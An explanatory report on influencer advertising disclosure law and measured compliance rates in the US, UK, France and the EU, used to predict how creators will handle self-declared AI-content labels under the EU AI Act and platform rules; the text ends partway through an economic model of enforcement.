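# What influencer ad disclosure predicts about self-declared AI labels

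## What must creators declare, and to whom?

A creator is anyone who publishes posts to an audience on a social media platform, and an influencer is a creator who earns money by promoting brands. Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union expect influencers to tell viewers when a brand has paid for a post. More recently, platforms and the EU have begun to ask creators to declare when a realistic image, video or voice was generated by artificial intelligence. In both cases, the creator knows the truth and everyone else mostly relies on the creator to report it.

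Suppose a brand sends a skincare influencer a serum and pays her to post a video about it. The video includes an AI-generated close-up of a woman's blotchy cheek clearing over two weeks. The influencer owes viewers both an ad disclosure and an AI label, and neither substitutes for the other. An ad disclosure is a statement or platform tag showing that a post is sponsored, meaning that the creator received money, goods, commission or some other benefit for it. She makes this disclosure directly to viewers. She usually declares the AI content to the platform first, on the upload form, and the platform then shows viewers a self-declared AI label, which is a label that appears because the creator asked for it.

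Ad disclosure has a long enough record to measure, and compliance has been mediocre. *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), a report from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), estimates that influencers adequately disclosed about 57% of their advertising posts on Instagram and TikTok. Whether creators will also under-declare AI use depends partly on how similar the two duties are, and they are less similar than a creator filling in an upload form might think.

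### Declaring payment

In the United States, the duty to disclose depends on the relationship between creator and brand. Under the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (2025), the national consumer protection agency, an endorser must disclose a "material connection", meaning any link with the seller that might affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement and that the audience does not reasonably expect. Such links include money, free products (even if the brand asks for nothing in return), and the chance of winning a prize.

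Whether creators must disclose a payment or gift depends as much on what the audience expects as on what they received. A film star who praises a food in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose the fee, because viewers assume there is one. A woodworker who receives an expensive lathe and praises it in online videos should disclose the gift if a significant minority of viewers probably don't know about it. In answers to common questions, Federal Trade Commission staff apply the same test to skincare and say that an influencer with an endorsement deal must disclose it even when she is only criticizing a competitor's product. The Guides do not have the force of law, but the agency can bring cases over practices that breach them under the general ban on deceptive advertising.

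The UK advertising code says "ads must be obviously identifiable as ads", and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) strongly advises labelling them "Ad" or "#ad". The ASA has ruled that "gifted", "affiliate" and "collab" are inadequate, so an influencer can try to disclose an ad and still break the code. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also advises against "#sponsored" in its guidance, *Social media endorsements*. The guidance treats any incentive as payment, including loans and unrequested gifts, however few followers the creator has. Since April 2025, the legislation behind the code's rules on identifying ads has been the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

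EU law reaches influencers largely through general consumer and media rules. The main consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Commission issued guidance in 2021 on applying it to influencers, but Luzak's *Influencer marketing as a potentially unfair commercial practice* observes that the guidance avoids black-and-white rules even on who counts as an influencer or a trader. Influencers whose videos qualify as an audiovisual media service must also make their advertising readily recognisable to viewers, according to a Commission text reproduced in True News' *Influencer e pubblicita. Lindagine dellUE* (2024). Some member states have gone further. France's 2023 influencer law bans some kinds of promotion outright, including promotion of plastic surgery, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

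Brands share responsibility for disclosure. In the UK, regulators can hold both the brand and the influencer responsible for a hidden ad. The CMA's *Social media endorsements* guidance for companies tells them to put labelling instructions in contracts, send the same instructions with free gifts, check the resulting posts and get mistakes corrected. American brands should likewise advise and monitor the people they supply. The Federal Trade Commission usually acts against advertisers and their agencies, but it may pursue an individual endorser who, for example, repeatedly fails to disclose after a warning. Every sponsored post therefore involves a second party that knows about the payment and has something to lose if the creator hides it.

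### Declaring AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that make AI tools, to mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The skincare influencer is a deployer. Viewers must be able to perceive her disclosure without special tools, at the latest when they first see the content, so she cannot rely on the hidden mark that the video generator left in her file.

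These duties apply from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs. Deployers got no extension, as Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* also reported. Creators do not have to label content they generated before August.

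The Act defines "deepfake" more broadly than everyday usage, in which the word usually means a forged video of a celebrity. Its definition covers image, audio or video content, made or manipulated with AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist, so the woman with the clearing cheek does not have to resemble any actual woman. The influencer does not have to intend to deceive, either. She has to consider who will foreseeably see the video, including children and older people who may be easier to fool, and it can be enough that the scene would mislead that part of her audience.

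Several of the European Commission's examples come from advertising. An AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it does in real life is a deepfake. Talking mice in a cheese commercial are not, and neither is a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, provided that the ad does not mislead anyone about the car. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure, but a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product in a video solely about what the product does would not qualify for this. Based on these examples, the cheek scene needs a full label, while an AI-generated bathroom shelf behind the real bottle probably needs none.

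Deciding whether content needs an AI label takes more judgement than most questions about payment. An influencer generally knows whether a brand gave her something, even if she is unsure whether a two-dollar sample matters. Whether an edit has turned footage into a deepfake is a matter of degree. The European Commission lists cosmetic adjustments among the edits that may be too minor to count, but says this depends on how they affect viewers' perception in the particular case. Smoothing someone's skin changes little in a holiday clip but could be the whole message of an advertisement for skin cream. Some missing AI labels will therefore come from honest confusion, which a simple count of missing labels cannot distinguish from concealment.

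A label also does not make the scene lawful. The CMA tells creators not to use photo or video filters to exaggerate a beauty product's results. If the AI-generated cheek clears faster than a real one could with the serum, the scene exaggerates the serum's results, even if the influencer declares both the ad and the use of AI.

The AI Act covers fewer people than the ad rules. It exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, and the European Commission says explicitly that this exemption applies to people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity counts as professional. The Act therefore covers working influencers, including those outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet, but not a hobbyist whose fake tornado video spreads just as widely. Rijsbosch,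 Bekavac and colleagues (2026), who audited labelling on four platforms in *Drowning in AI Slop*, expect that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

Brands can also fall outside the AI Act's labelling duty. A company that commissions an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The same reasoning would seem to excuse a skincare brand that pays an influencer and leaves the production to her. If the brand directs the use of AI, it becomes a deployer even when freelancers operate the tool. But in an ordinary arm's-length deal, the brand shares responsibility for the ad disclosure and not for the AI label. *Labelling deepfakes under EU law* argues that the AI Act is not the only source of the duty to label AI content, and points to the directives on unfair commercial practices and misleading advertising. On that view, a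 brand could still have to answer for an unlabelled AI scene in its own promotion.

Platforms that only host other people's deepfakes are not deployers either. Their responsibility comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. The measures the law lists for this include marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag them. Rijsbosch and colleagues call this a clear expectation, though not a direct legal obligation. The expectation covers convincing fakes made with any technique, whereas the AI Act covers only those made with AI. China and India go further and require platforms to verify creators' declarations.

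The two EU laws overlap when a creator uploads content. She can meet her own duty under Article 50 by using the platform's labelling tool, as long as the resulting label is clear and distinguishable. If it isn't, she remains responsible.

### What the platforms ask for

Platforms wrote most of their AI rules before Article 50 took effect. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed et al., 2026) examined 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI-generated content. These rules apply to hobbyists as well as professionals, which matters because the AI Act exempts many people. Their scope varies a good deal.

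The table compares four platforms in the second half of 2026. It draws on the policy survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues and on pages published by Meta (which owns Instagram), TikTok (2025) and YouTube (*Disclosing use of GenAI content*). C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file.

| Platform | What creators must declare | What they need not declare | What can trigger an automatic label |
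|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, if digitally made or altered | Still images; cartoon-style video | Meta's own AI tools; industry-standard signals in the file |
| TikTok | AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic scenes or people | Content without realistic scenes or people | TikTok's AI effects; C2PA data; detection models |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI music as a video's main focus | Beauty filters; colour correction; a clone of the creator's own voice; plainly unreal scenes | YouTube's own AI tools; C2PA data; internal detection systems |
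| X | Nothing; the label is optional | All AI content, though X prohibits some manipulated media | X does not specify |

The skincare influencer would have to declare her video on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. On X she could leave the label off without breaking a platform rule, but EU law would still require her to declare the video. If she replaced the video with a photorealistic still of the cheek, TikTok would require a declaration but Instagram would not. The EU definition of a deepfake includes images, so a professional can follow Instagram's rule and still break the law. Instagram also requires a label on a reel with a realistic AI-generated narrator, while a YouTuber who clones her own voice for the narration does not have to declare it.

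Meta also treats advertisements separately from what it calls organic content. It says it labels image ads that an advertiser has created or materially edited with Meta's own generative tools. An influencer's sponsored post presumably counts as organic, since the brand pays the influencer and not Meta. If the brand then pays Meta to run the same material as an ad, a different labelling scheme applies.

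In September 2026 Instagram added a rule for whole accounts. A profile that presents an AI-generated person as the identity behind it must carry a profile label, or Instagram stops recommending it. Creators who only use AI tools are exempt, as TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* explains. According to Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule*, Instagram notifies the accounts it detects, and their owners can add the label or appeal.

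### Three routes to an AI label

A creator's declaration is only one way a post can get an AI label. On YouTube, creators answer a yes-or-no question about AI use when they upload a video, and YouTube labels the video if they answer yes. This method needs only a form and works for content made with any tool, but it depends entirely on creators understanding the rule and choosing to follow it.

A provenance signal can produce the label without the creator's help. The signal is machine-readable information that the generating tool attaches to the file, such as metadata, a signed C2PA credential or an invisible watermark. The platform reads it at upload and adds a platform-applied AI label. Article 50's duty on tool makers is largely meant to support this method, which fails when a tool adds no signal or someone removes it. Meta warns that not all AI content contains the information needed to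 identify it. An accurate signal may also reflect only a minor edit, such as an ordinary photo editor using AI to resize a picture. Meta therefore labels the post itself only when AI created the content, and puts the notice for AI-modified content in a menu.

The remaining way to identify AI content is a classifier, a program that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. A classifier doesn't depend on an honest creator or an intact provenance signal, but it will sometimes produce false positives, wrongly flagging genuine footage as AI. In May 2026, YouTube began using this kind of detection for creators who leave the AI question unanswered, according to its announcement, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. A creator who disagrees with the result can usually change the answer to "no", but not if she made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if the video's C2PA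 data show that AI generated it entirely.

Viewers and researchers cannot always tell whether the creator or the platform applied a label. Instagram and TikTok show the difference, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no visible distinction on YouTube. A rise in labelled videos there could mean that creators have become more candid or that YouTube has become better at detecting AI content.

Sponsored posts have no equivalent of the provenance signal, because the video file doesn't record the contract, email or parcel through which the brand and the creator made their deal. Regulators have to infer payment from traces such as discount codes, affiliate links and repeated, unqualified praise. An uploaded AI-generated scene may contain evidence of how it was made, which gives platforms a chance to detect undeclared AI use that advertising regulators never had with undeclared payments.

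## How often do influencers disclose paid posts?

Influencers leave a large share of their sponsored posts undisclosed, but nobody knows exactly how large. Published estimates of the disclosure rate, the share of posts requiring an ad disclosure that have one, range from about 4% on Twitter (now X) to 84% in France. Rates differ by country and year, but much of the gap comes from how researchers count. They can easily count posts marked "#ad", but to calculate the rate they also have to estimate how many sponsored posts have no label.

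Academic researchers have mostly tackled this with software. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, looked for links that earn the creator a commission. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, trained classifiers to recognise the language of advertising, as did Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*

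Regulators have relied more on human inspectors. Consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 576 influencers for the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024). In the UK, the ASA followed its 2024 monitoring of Instagram and TikTok with a check on travel posts, *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). France's advertising self-regulator, the Autorité de régulation professionnelle de la publicité (ARPP), combines keyword searches with AI and reports its results in *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) and a shorter summary (2026).

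| Source | Posts from | Country or platform | Sample | Unit counted | Method of finding ads | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | 2017 | YouTube, Pinterest | 3,472 videos and 18,237 pins with affiliate links | Posts | Affiliate links | YouTube 10%, Pinterest 7% (any label) |
| Ershov and colleagues | 2014–2021 | Twitter | 101.5 million posts mentioning 268 brands | Posts | Text classifier, corrected for errors | 4%, or at most 18% (any label) |
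| Bertaglia and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Instagram in four countries | 1 million posts by 400 influencers | Posts | Text classifier | Germany 78%, Brazil 15%, US 12%, Netherlands 7% (any label) |
| European Commission | Published 2024 | 22 EU countries, Norway, Iceland; seven platforms | 576 influencers | Creators | Inspection by authorities | 20% (systematic disclosure) |
| ASA | 2024 | UK; Instagram, TikTok | 769 likely ads from randomly chosen accounts | Posts | AI filter, then expert review | 57% (adequate label) |
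| ASA | 2024 | UK; Instagram | Ads from 122 accounts first monitored for a 2021 report | Posts | AI filter, then expert review | 49% (adequate label) |
| ASA | November 2025 | UK; Instagram, TikTok | 276 travel ads, curated sample | Posts | AI monitoring, then expert review | 20% (adequate label) |
| ARPP | First half of 2025 | France; Instagram, TikTok, YouTube | 9,810 confirmed collaborations | Posts | Keywords and AI | 84% (at least a partial label) |

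### Finding ads that carry no label

Mathur and colleagues had the firmest evidence of payment because they looked for affiliate links. An affiliate link is customised for one creator, who earns a commission when viewers buy through it. In 2017 the researchers collected 2.1 million Pinterest pins and about 516,000 YouTube videos. They found the videos by randomly generating the first five characters of video IDs and taking whatever matched. Fewer than 1% of the videos and pins contained affiliate links. Of those that did, about 10% of the videos and 7% of the pins had any disclosure in the description.

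This method involves little guesswork, but it covers only one kind of deal, so it misses flat fees, free products and discount codes. The researchers also searched only for English disclosures in written descriptions. They checked the footage of 20 affiliate videos for disclosures and found none, but even if a tenth of all such videos had them, a sample of 20 would include none about one time in eight.

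The ASA had to infer payment from the posts themselves. It sampled 3,734 pieces of content from 212 randomly chosen accounts, each with at least 50,000 followers. An AI model classified 1,715 pieces as ordinary content. Experts reviewed the other 2,019 and judged 769 of them likely to be ads. They looked for discount codes, unbroken praise, known brand ambassadorships and labelled versions of the same content elsewhere. They found adequate labels on 438 of the 769, or 57%.

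The experts also treated an ad label as a sign of advertising. That is reasonable, but it raises the measured disclosure rate, because nearly every labelled ad is counted, while an unlabelled ad is counted only if it shows some other sign of being one. If 5% of the posts the AI model set aside (about 86) were well-hidden ads, the rate would fall from 57% to 51%. The ASA also accepted labels as adequate when its past rulings did not settle the question. Some of the gushing posts it counted as hidden ads may have been unpaid, which would push the true rate up, but on balance 57% is probably a little too high.

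In France, ARPP changed how it searches for ads, which allows a direct comparison of methods. Until 2024 it searched the text of posts for phrases such as "in partnership with". These phrases already partly disclose the deal, so the search mostly found ads with at least a partial label. In 2025 ARPP added a large language model that analyses text, sound and images together. The share of breaches it detected rose from 5% to 23%, which ARPP attributes to better detection rather than worse behaviour.

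Kolsquare's *France sees high transparency in influencer partnerships across all creator sizes* (2025), an article from an influencer marketing company, breaks down the results for the first half of 2025. According to the keyword method, creators had identified 97% of their collaborations. According to the AI method, they had fully disclosed 66%, partly disclosed 11% and not disclosed 23%. ARPP's listed compliance rate of 84% combines the two methods and includes partial labels. The 66% is the better figure to compare with the UK's 57%, and on that measure the two countries look fairly similar.

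Bertaglia and colleagues used captions alone to look for undisclosed ads. They trained a language model on the captions of disclosed ads, with the labels removed, and used it to flag similar captions among a million Instagram posts. To check the American version of the model, 15 master's students in law and technology read 1,210 posts. The model flagged about two-thirds of the undisclosed ads that the students identified (151 of 224). The students judged 37% of the unlabelled posts in their sample to be ads, while the model flagged about 14% of the unlabelled American posts in the full collection. If the students were right, the American disclosure rate would be closer to 5% than to 12%.

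Germany's disclosure rate of 78% is far higher than the other three countries' rates. Bertaglia and colleagues found that ads, including hidden ones, made up a similar share of posts in all four countries (15% to 21%), so German influencers were labelling more of their ads rather than advertising more. German courts had heard many cases about hidden advertising, and some lower courts held that commercial influencers should label every post. Cautious influencers may therefore have labelled posts that nobody paid for, which would inflate the rate. Ershov and colleagues cite another study of German Instagram influencers, which found that 40% to 60% of sponsored posts were undisclosed.

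Outsiders can seldom recheck estimates like these. *Computational studies in influencer marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that 73% of the datasets were unavailable. Most of the studies focused on improving commercial results, with little attention to whether influencers followed the rules.

### Correcting the Twitter estimate for classifier error

Ershov and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting every post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands with more than 500,000 Twitter followers each. Of these posts, 773,393 carried a disclosure such as "#ad" and about 100.7 million did not. The researchers had to estimate how many of the unlabelled posts were sponsored, without any confirmed examples of hidden ads to learn from.

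The researchers trained a classifier using disclosed ads as stand-ins for hidden ones. To find examples of organic (unpaid) posts, they identified the phrases most common in disclosed ads and in unlabelled posts. They then selected unlabelled posts that contained a typical unlabelled phrase, such as "laugh out loud" or "last night", and no typical advertising phrase, such as "use code" or "limited edition". They deleted these phrases before training so that the classifier would have to rely on the rest of the wording. On posts held back from training, it correctly classified 91.8% of the organic examples and 89.2% of the sponsored ones.

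The researchers then ran the classifier on the remaining 97 million unlabelled posts. It classed 76.0% as organic and 24.0% as sponsored. That 24.0% includes many false positives, because organic posts are so numerous that even a modest error rate produces a lot of them. Ershov and colleagues corrected for this using the known error rates. Let *p* be the true share of organic posts. The posts classed as organic consist of the organic posts that the classifier got right and the sponsored posts that it got wrong:

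0.760 = 0.918 × *p* + 0.108 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.760 − 0.108) / (0.918 − 0.108) ≈ 0.80

A batch of 1,000 unlabelled posts would therefore contain about 804 organic posts and 196 hidden ads. The classifier flags roughly 241 posts, of which 175 are hidden ads and 66 are organic posts flagged by mistake. It misses the other 21 hidden ads. Because the mistaken flags outnumber the misses, the correction lowers the estimated share of hidden ads from 24.0% to 19.6%.

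About 19 million of the 97 million posts (19.6%) were undisclosed ads. Only 773,393 ads were disclosed, so about 96% of all sponsored posts were undisclosed.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the training examples. Creators have more to gain from hiding an ad that could pass for a personal opinion, so hidden ads may sound less commercial than disclosed ones. A classifier trained on blatant ads would miss some of these hidden ads, and the true undisclosed share would be higher than 96%. Ershov and colleagues think this is the most likely bias in their sponsored examples, but they acknowledge that the bias could go the other way if creators skip the label when an ad is already obvious.

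The organic examples could make the estimate too high. They were chosen for phrases like "laugh out loud", so they are probably chattier than the average unpaid post. The classifier might mistake plain, informative posts for ads more often than its 8.2% error rate on the chatty examples suggests. If it mistook 20% of organic posts for ads, the same formula would put hidden ads at about 6% of unlabelled posts instead of 19.6%, and at a 24% error rate it would put them at zero.

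To address this problem, Ershov and colleagues trained another version of the classifier with randomly chosen unlabelled posts as its organic examples. These posts aren't unusually chatty, but some are hidden ads, which makes the classifier less likely to class similar posts as sponsored. The researchers therefore treat the result, 82% undisclosed, as a lower bound. When they had ChatGPT sort the training examples instead, they got 97%.

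The conclusion that most of the ads were undisclosed is safer than any exact percentage, because unlabelled posts outnumbered labelled ones by about 130 to 1. Even if only 1% of the unlabelled posts were hidden ads, they would number about a million, more than all the disclosed ads.

A harder problem is that the classifier detects advertising language, not payment. A fan who repeats a shop's special offer without being paid may sound just like a paid influencer. Two of the researchers' other checks are reassuring, though neither can establish that anyone was paid. The classifier rated nearly all of a separate set of tweets about Brexit as organic, and it gave higher scores to positive posts with identical wording, which often come from a brand's script.

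The Twitter estimate also covers a different population, anyone who mentioned a big brand on Twitter up to 2021, whereas the ASA looked at established influencers on Instagram and TikTok in 2024. The gap between 4% and 57% is therefore weak evidence that British influencers are more honest than others, or that influencers in general have improved.

### Posts, creators and the standard for a label

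The EU sweep counted influencers, and its standard was demanding, since someone who labels nine ads out of ten would fail. Of the 576 influencers, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. If every influencer labelled each ad independently with a probability of 57%, and inspectors looked at three ads per person, only about 19% of the influencers would have labelled all three. Real influencers vary more, since some label almost everything and others almost nothing, but the EU's 20% and the UK's 57% could still describe much the same behaviour.

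The disclosure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a label. In France in 2020, creators indicated the partnership in some way in 73% of the posts examined but fully complied with the rules in only 32%, according to an infographic from ARPP (2022). Researchers who search for hashtags automatically tend to use the looser standard and accept a label wherever it appears. If the ASA had accepted any attempt at a label, its 57% would have risen to roughly 65%, assuming failed attempts were as common in its random sample as in its monitoring as a whole.

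Regulators also find lower disclosure rates when they choose accounts they already suspect. In 2024, the ASA found adequate disclosure on 49% of ads from the 122 UK accounts it had monitored before (up from 35% in 2021), compared with 57% in the random sample. Critics of the earlier exercise had argued that it focused on accounts people had complained about. The 2024 figures suggest that this focus did lower the rate, though the eight-point gap is small compared with the differences between search methods.

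The figure from the French consumer authority, the DGCCRF, is similarly selective. Its *Marketing d'influence* (2023) reports that six in ten of the roughly 60 influencers it targeted from 2021 broke the rules. Those rules covered consumer rights as well as advertising, so this is not a disclosure rate. Ershov and colleagues also mention small sweeps by authorities in France, Spain, the UK and Ireland, which found between 50% and 80% of commercial content undisclosed.

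The ASA's travel check has the same limitation. The ASA chose travel because its 2024 monitoring had found poor disclosure in that sector, and it drew the posts from a curated mix of dedicated travel influencers and others who posted about travel. The 20% rate confirms a problem in travel, but it doesn't mean that disclosure across the UK fell from 57% to 20% in a year.

### How disclosure fails

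Most failures involve no label at all. In the ASA's 2024 monitoring, creators made no attempt to disclose 82% of the ads that the ASA classed as undisclosed or inadequately disclosed. This figure covers all three groups of accounts, including those with a record of complaints. The pattern was similar in the travel check, where 69% of the ads had no disclosure and another 11% had an inadequate one.

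An influencer may not realise that a free hotel room counts as payment, so a missing label does not prove intent to deceive. But few disclosure failures come from creators who tried to comply and picked the wrong word, so better advice on wording could fix only a minority of them.

Creators who use the wrong word tend to choose one that describes their relationship with the brand without mentioning advertising. UK travel influencers wrote "gifted", "hosted", "invite" or "PR", and some shortened "affiliate" to "a f". In the EU sweep, 38% of influencers used wording such as "collaboration", "partnership" or a general thank-you to the brand instead of the platforms' own disclosure labels.

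Mathur and colleagues found YouTube creators asking viewers to "support the channel" by shopping through their links, without explaining how that helped. The Federal Trade Commission recommends a short explanation that the creator earns a commission. Only 1.8% of the affiliate videos and 2.4% of the affiliate pins had one. Many of the others said only that a link was an affiliate link, which the Commission considers insufficient because viewers may not know what that means.

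Creators can also put an adequate label where few people will see it. Only 34% of the influencers in the EU sweep made their disclosure visible without an extra step, such as scrolling down or clicking "read more". Instagram cuts off long captions, and creators usually put disclosure hashtags at the end, according to Bertaglia and colleagues. Captions on sponsored posts are nearly twice as long as those on other posts, so their hashtags are more likely to be hidden. German influencers, who disclosed most often, also did so more visibly, usually in ordinary words near the start of the caption.

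German influencers had a high disclosure rate but rarely used Instagram's "paid partnership" tag, which appears above the picture and is the hardest disclosure to overlook. Only 3% of their disclosed posts used the tag, compared with 31% in Brazil and 27% in the Netherlands, where influencers disclosed far fewer of their ads. A prominent platform tool evidently does not guarantee a high disclosure rate.

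Some campaigns disclose the payment in only some of their posts, so a viewer who sees only the first post cannot tell that the influencer was paid. The ASA saw influencers publish several unlabelled posts from a sponsored trip and reveal the sponsorship only in the last one. Others published an unlabelled post that sent viewers to a labelled Story for the shopping links. In the travel check, 50 of the 143 ads from dedicated travel influencers led to blogs containing affiliate links that the influencers had not disclosed upfront.

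Influencers also often fail to disclose when they promote their own businesses. In the EU sweep, 40% of influencers endorsed their own products, services or brands, and 60% of those did not disclose this consistently or at all. UK influencers can omit the label if the context makes their ownership clear, for example when the brand carries their full name. The ASA has ruled that a brand name merely derived from the influencer's name is not clear enough.

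### Which brands and creators disclose least

In the study by Ershov and colleagues, younger brands and those with larger Twitter followings had the lowest disclosure rates, but the differences were small. The undisclosed share of sponsored posts was about two percentage points higher for brands founded after 2000 than for older ones. In 2021, 97% of the median brand's sponsored posts were undisclosed, and even a brand at the 95th percentile for disclosure had about 80% undisclosed.

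Department stores and health products and services had noticeably better disclosure than most other categories, although Walgreens was the only brand in the health group. For nine brands, including Best Buy, Foot Locker and Disney, labels moved to the start of posts after the Federal Trade Commission called for this in late 2019, and the share of ads with a disclosure rose sharply. These nine brands made up only 3.4% of the sample.

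The sample probably leaves out the brands whose influencers disclose least, because Ershov and colleagues included a brand only if they could find at least ten disclosed sponsored posts mentioning it in 2021.

Differences between industries are harder to establish. In the UK, influencers adequately disclosed fewer than half of their fashion and travel ads, and the rate for technology ads was also low in the random sample. Mathur and colleagues found some disclosure in about 22% of affiliate videos in YouTube's how-to and style category, the highest rate of any category there. On Pinterest, the rates for beauty and women's fashion were between 0.5% and 2.5%. Similar products can evidently have very different disclosure rates on different platforms. The researchers suspect that fashion and beauty creators on YouTube had become more aware of the American rules.

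Small influencers in France used to disclose less often than large ones, perhaps because they had less experience with brands and attracted less scrutiny, but the measured gap has nearly closed. In 2023, creators with fewer than 10,000 followers failed to identify 23% of their sponsored posts, compared with 8% for large creators. By 2025 the figures were 7% and 6%, according to Kolsquare. Both are well below the 23% that ARPP's AI method found undisclosed across all creators, so a gap could remain among ads that are harder to detect. The ASA found no significant difference by audience size either, but its random sample excluded creators with fewer than 50,000 followers, and therefore beginners.

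Individual habits may matter more than audience size. Bertaglia and colleagues found that 17% of the German accounts they studied produced 80% of the country's disclosures. Either these influencers had most of the sponsorship deals, or they labelled theirs much more carefully than the others did.

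## What does enforcement do to disclosure?

Enforcement can make influencers label far more of their ads, but the best evidence, from Germany, suggests that it also leads them to run more ads. In October 2016, the German state media authorities announced that existing rules on labelling advertising applied to social media, and that free products counted as payment. Lawsuits soon followed, and in 2017 courts began to fine influencers who hid their ads. Spain took no comparable action until 2022.

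Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared Instagram posts by German and Spanish influencers before and after the German crackdown. They subtracted the change in Spain from the change in Germany, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new Instagram feature, cancels out. The remainder is an estimate of the crackdown's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

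German influencers widely adopted disclosure. They also posted 12% more sponsored content, and their followers engaged less. The share of unlabeled posts that were probably ads rose by 10%, as Mitchell explains in *When ad transparency backfires* (Rotman Insights Hub). Both percentages are relative, so a 12% increase would take an influencer from 25 ads per 100 posts to 28.

Ershov and Mitchell describe how they made the comparison in an earlier version of the paper (2021). They started with 12,000 randomly selected influencers, half from each country, and kept 618 Germans and 560 Spaniards who matched on topic, the year they joined Instagram, and their posting frequency and engagement in 2015. Before matching, the Germans got about 300 more likes per post than the Spaniards and posted about six fewer times a month. After matching, the differences were small and statistically insignificant.

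The researchers found labelled ads by searching captions for disclosure words. To find hidden ads, they trained four classifiers on about 300,000 German posts from 2018, with the disclosure words removed, and looked for unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones. In the 2021 version of the paper, the share of posts with a label rose by about nine percentage points from a base of 5%. The number of posts per month did not change significantly, so the extra ads replaced ordinary posts.

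### Did hidden advertising increase?

Mitchell says that the number of undisclosed ads in Germany rose relative to Spain, but the figures are also consistent with little change in that number. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts, of which 5 have an ad label and 95 do not, and a quarter of the unlabelled posts (about 24) are hidden ads. After the crackdown, 14 posts have a label and 86 do not. If the hidden share of the unlabelled posts rises by 10%, from 25% to 27.5%, the influencer still publishes about 24 hidden ads. An unlabelled post is now more likely to be a hidden ad, mainly because there are fewer unlabelled posts.

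This calculation is rough, because it combines the published 10% with the draft's disclosure figures and treats averages across influencers as if they described one person. But the draft's own estimates give much the same result for three of its four classifiers. The fourth, a random forest, points to a clear increase in hidden ads. The safest conclusion is that enforcement added many labelled ads but did little to reduce hidden ones.

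The measured rise in total advertising also depends on the classifiers, which were trained on German posts written after the crackdown. They might recognise ads from that place and period more readily than ads from Spain or from earlier years. Ershov and Mitchell also tried a measure that did not depend on the German training posts, a fixed list of keywords that included discount offers, web links and nearly 1,000 brand names. The share of posts with such keywords also rose, but only by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 45%, a relative increase of about 4%.

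Another worry is that Germany and Spain might already have been diverging. The researchers found no significant differences in trend before November 2016, and they controlled for income, population and how often people in each country searched for Instagram on Google. But they selected influencers who had at least 10,000 followers in May 2019, so anyone who gave up or lost their audience after the crackdown is missing from the data.

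It is harder to tell how much engagement fell. The draft estimated a fall of 483 likes per post, compared with an average of 769 before the crackdown, and 23 comments per post, compared with an average of 17. The estimated fall in comments can exceed the earlier average only because engagement was growing everywhere. Both estimates are shortfalls relative to the Spanish trend, not drops from the earlier level.

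### How exposing ads can produce more of them

Ershov and Mitchell's draft includes a model in which labels can make hidden advertising more attractive, the opposite of what regulators usually assume. Each time an influencer posts, she chooses between an ad and an unpaid post. The ad earns her more for every like, but the more likely viewers think a post is an ad, the less they engage with it. They cannot see the payment, so they judge by wording such as "sale", which suggests an ad, or "love", which suggests a personal post.

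Suppose a new rule forces a label onto a fraction *q* of all sponsored posts. In the model, viewers ignore labelled ads completely, so only the remaining 1 − *q* earn anything. This lowers the return on sponsoring. But the labels also remove ads from the unlabelled pool. Viewers now have more reason to think an unlabelled product recommendation is genuine, so the ads that escape the rule get more trust than before. An unlabelled holiday photo gains much less trust, because viewers hardly suspected it before the rule.

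Let *v* be the value to the influencer of a like on an unpaid post, relative to a like on an ad. It varies from one occasion to the next, depending on what brands are offering. She chooses the ad whenever

*v* < (1 − *q*) × (engagement with a hidden ad / engagement with an unpaid post).

A stricter rule lowers 1 − *q* and raises the ratio it is multiplied by. She runs fewer ads if the product falls and more if it rises.

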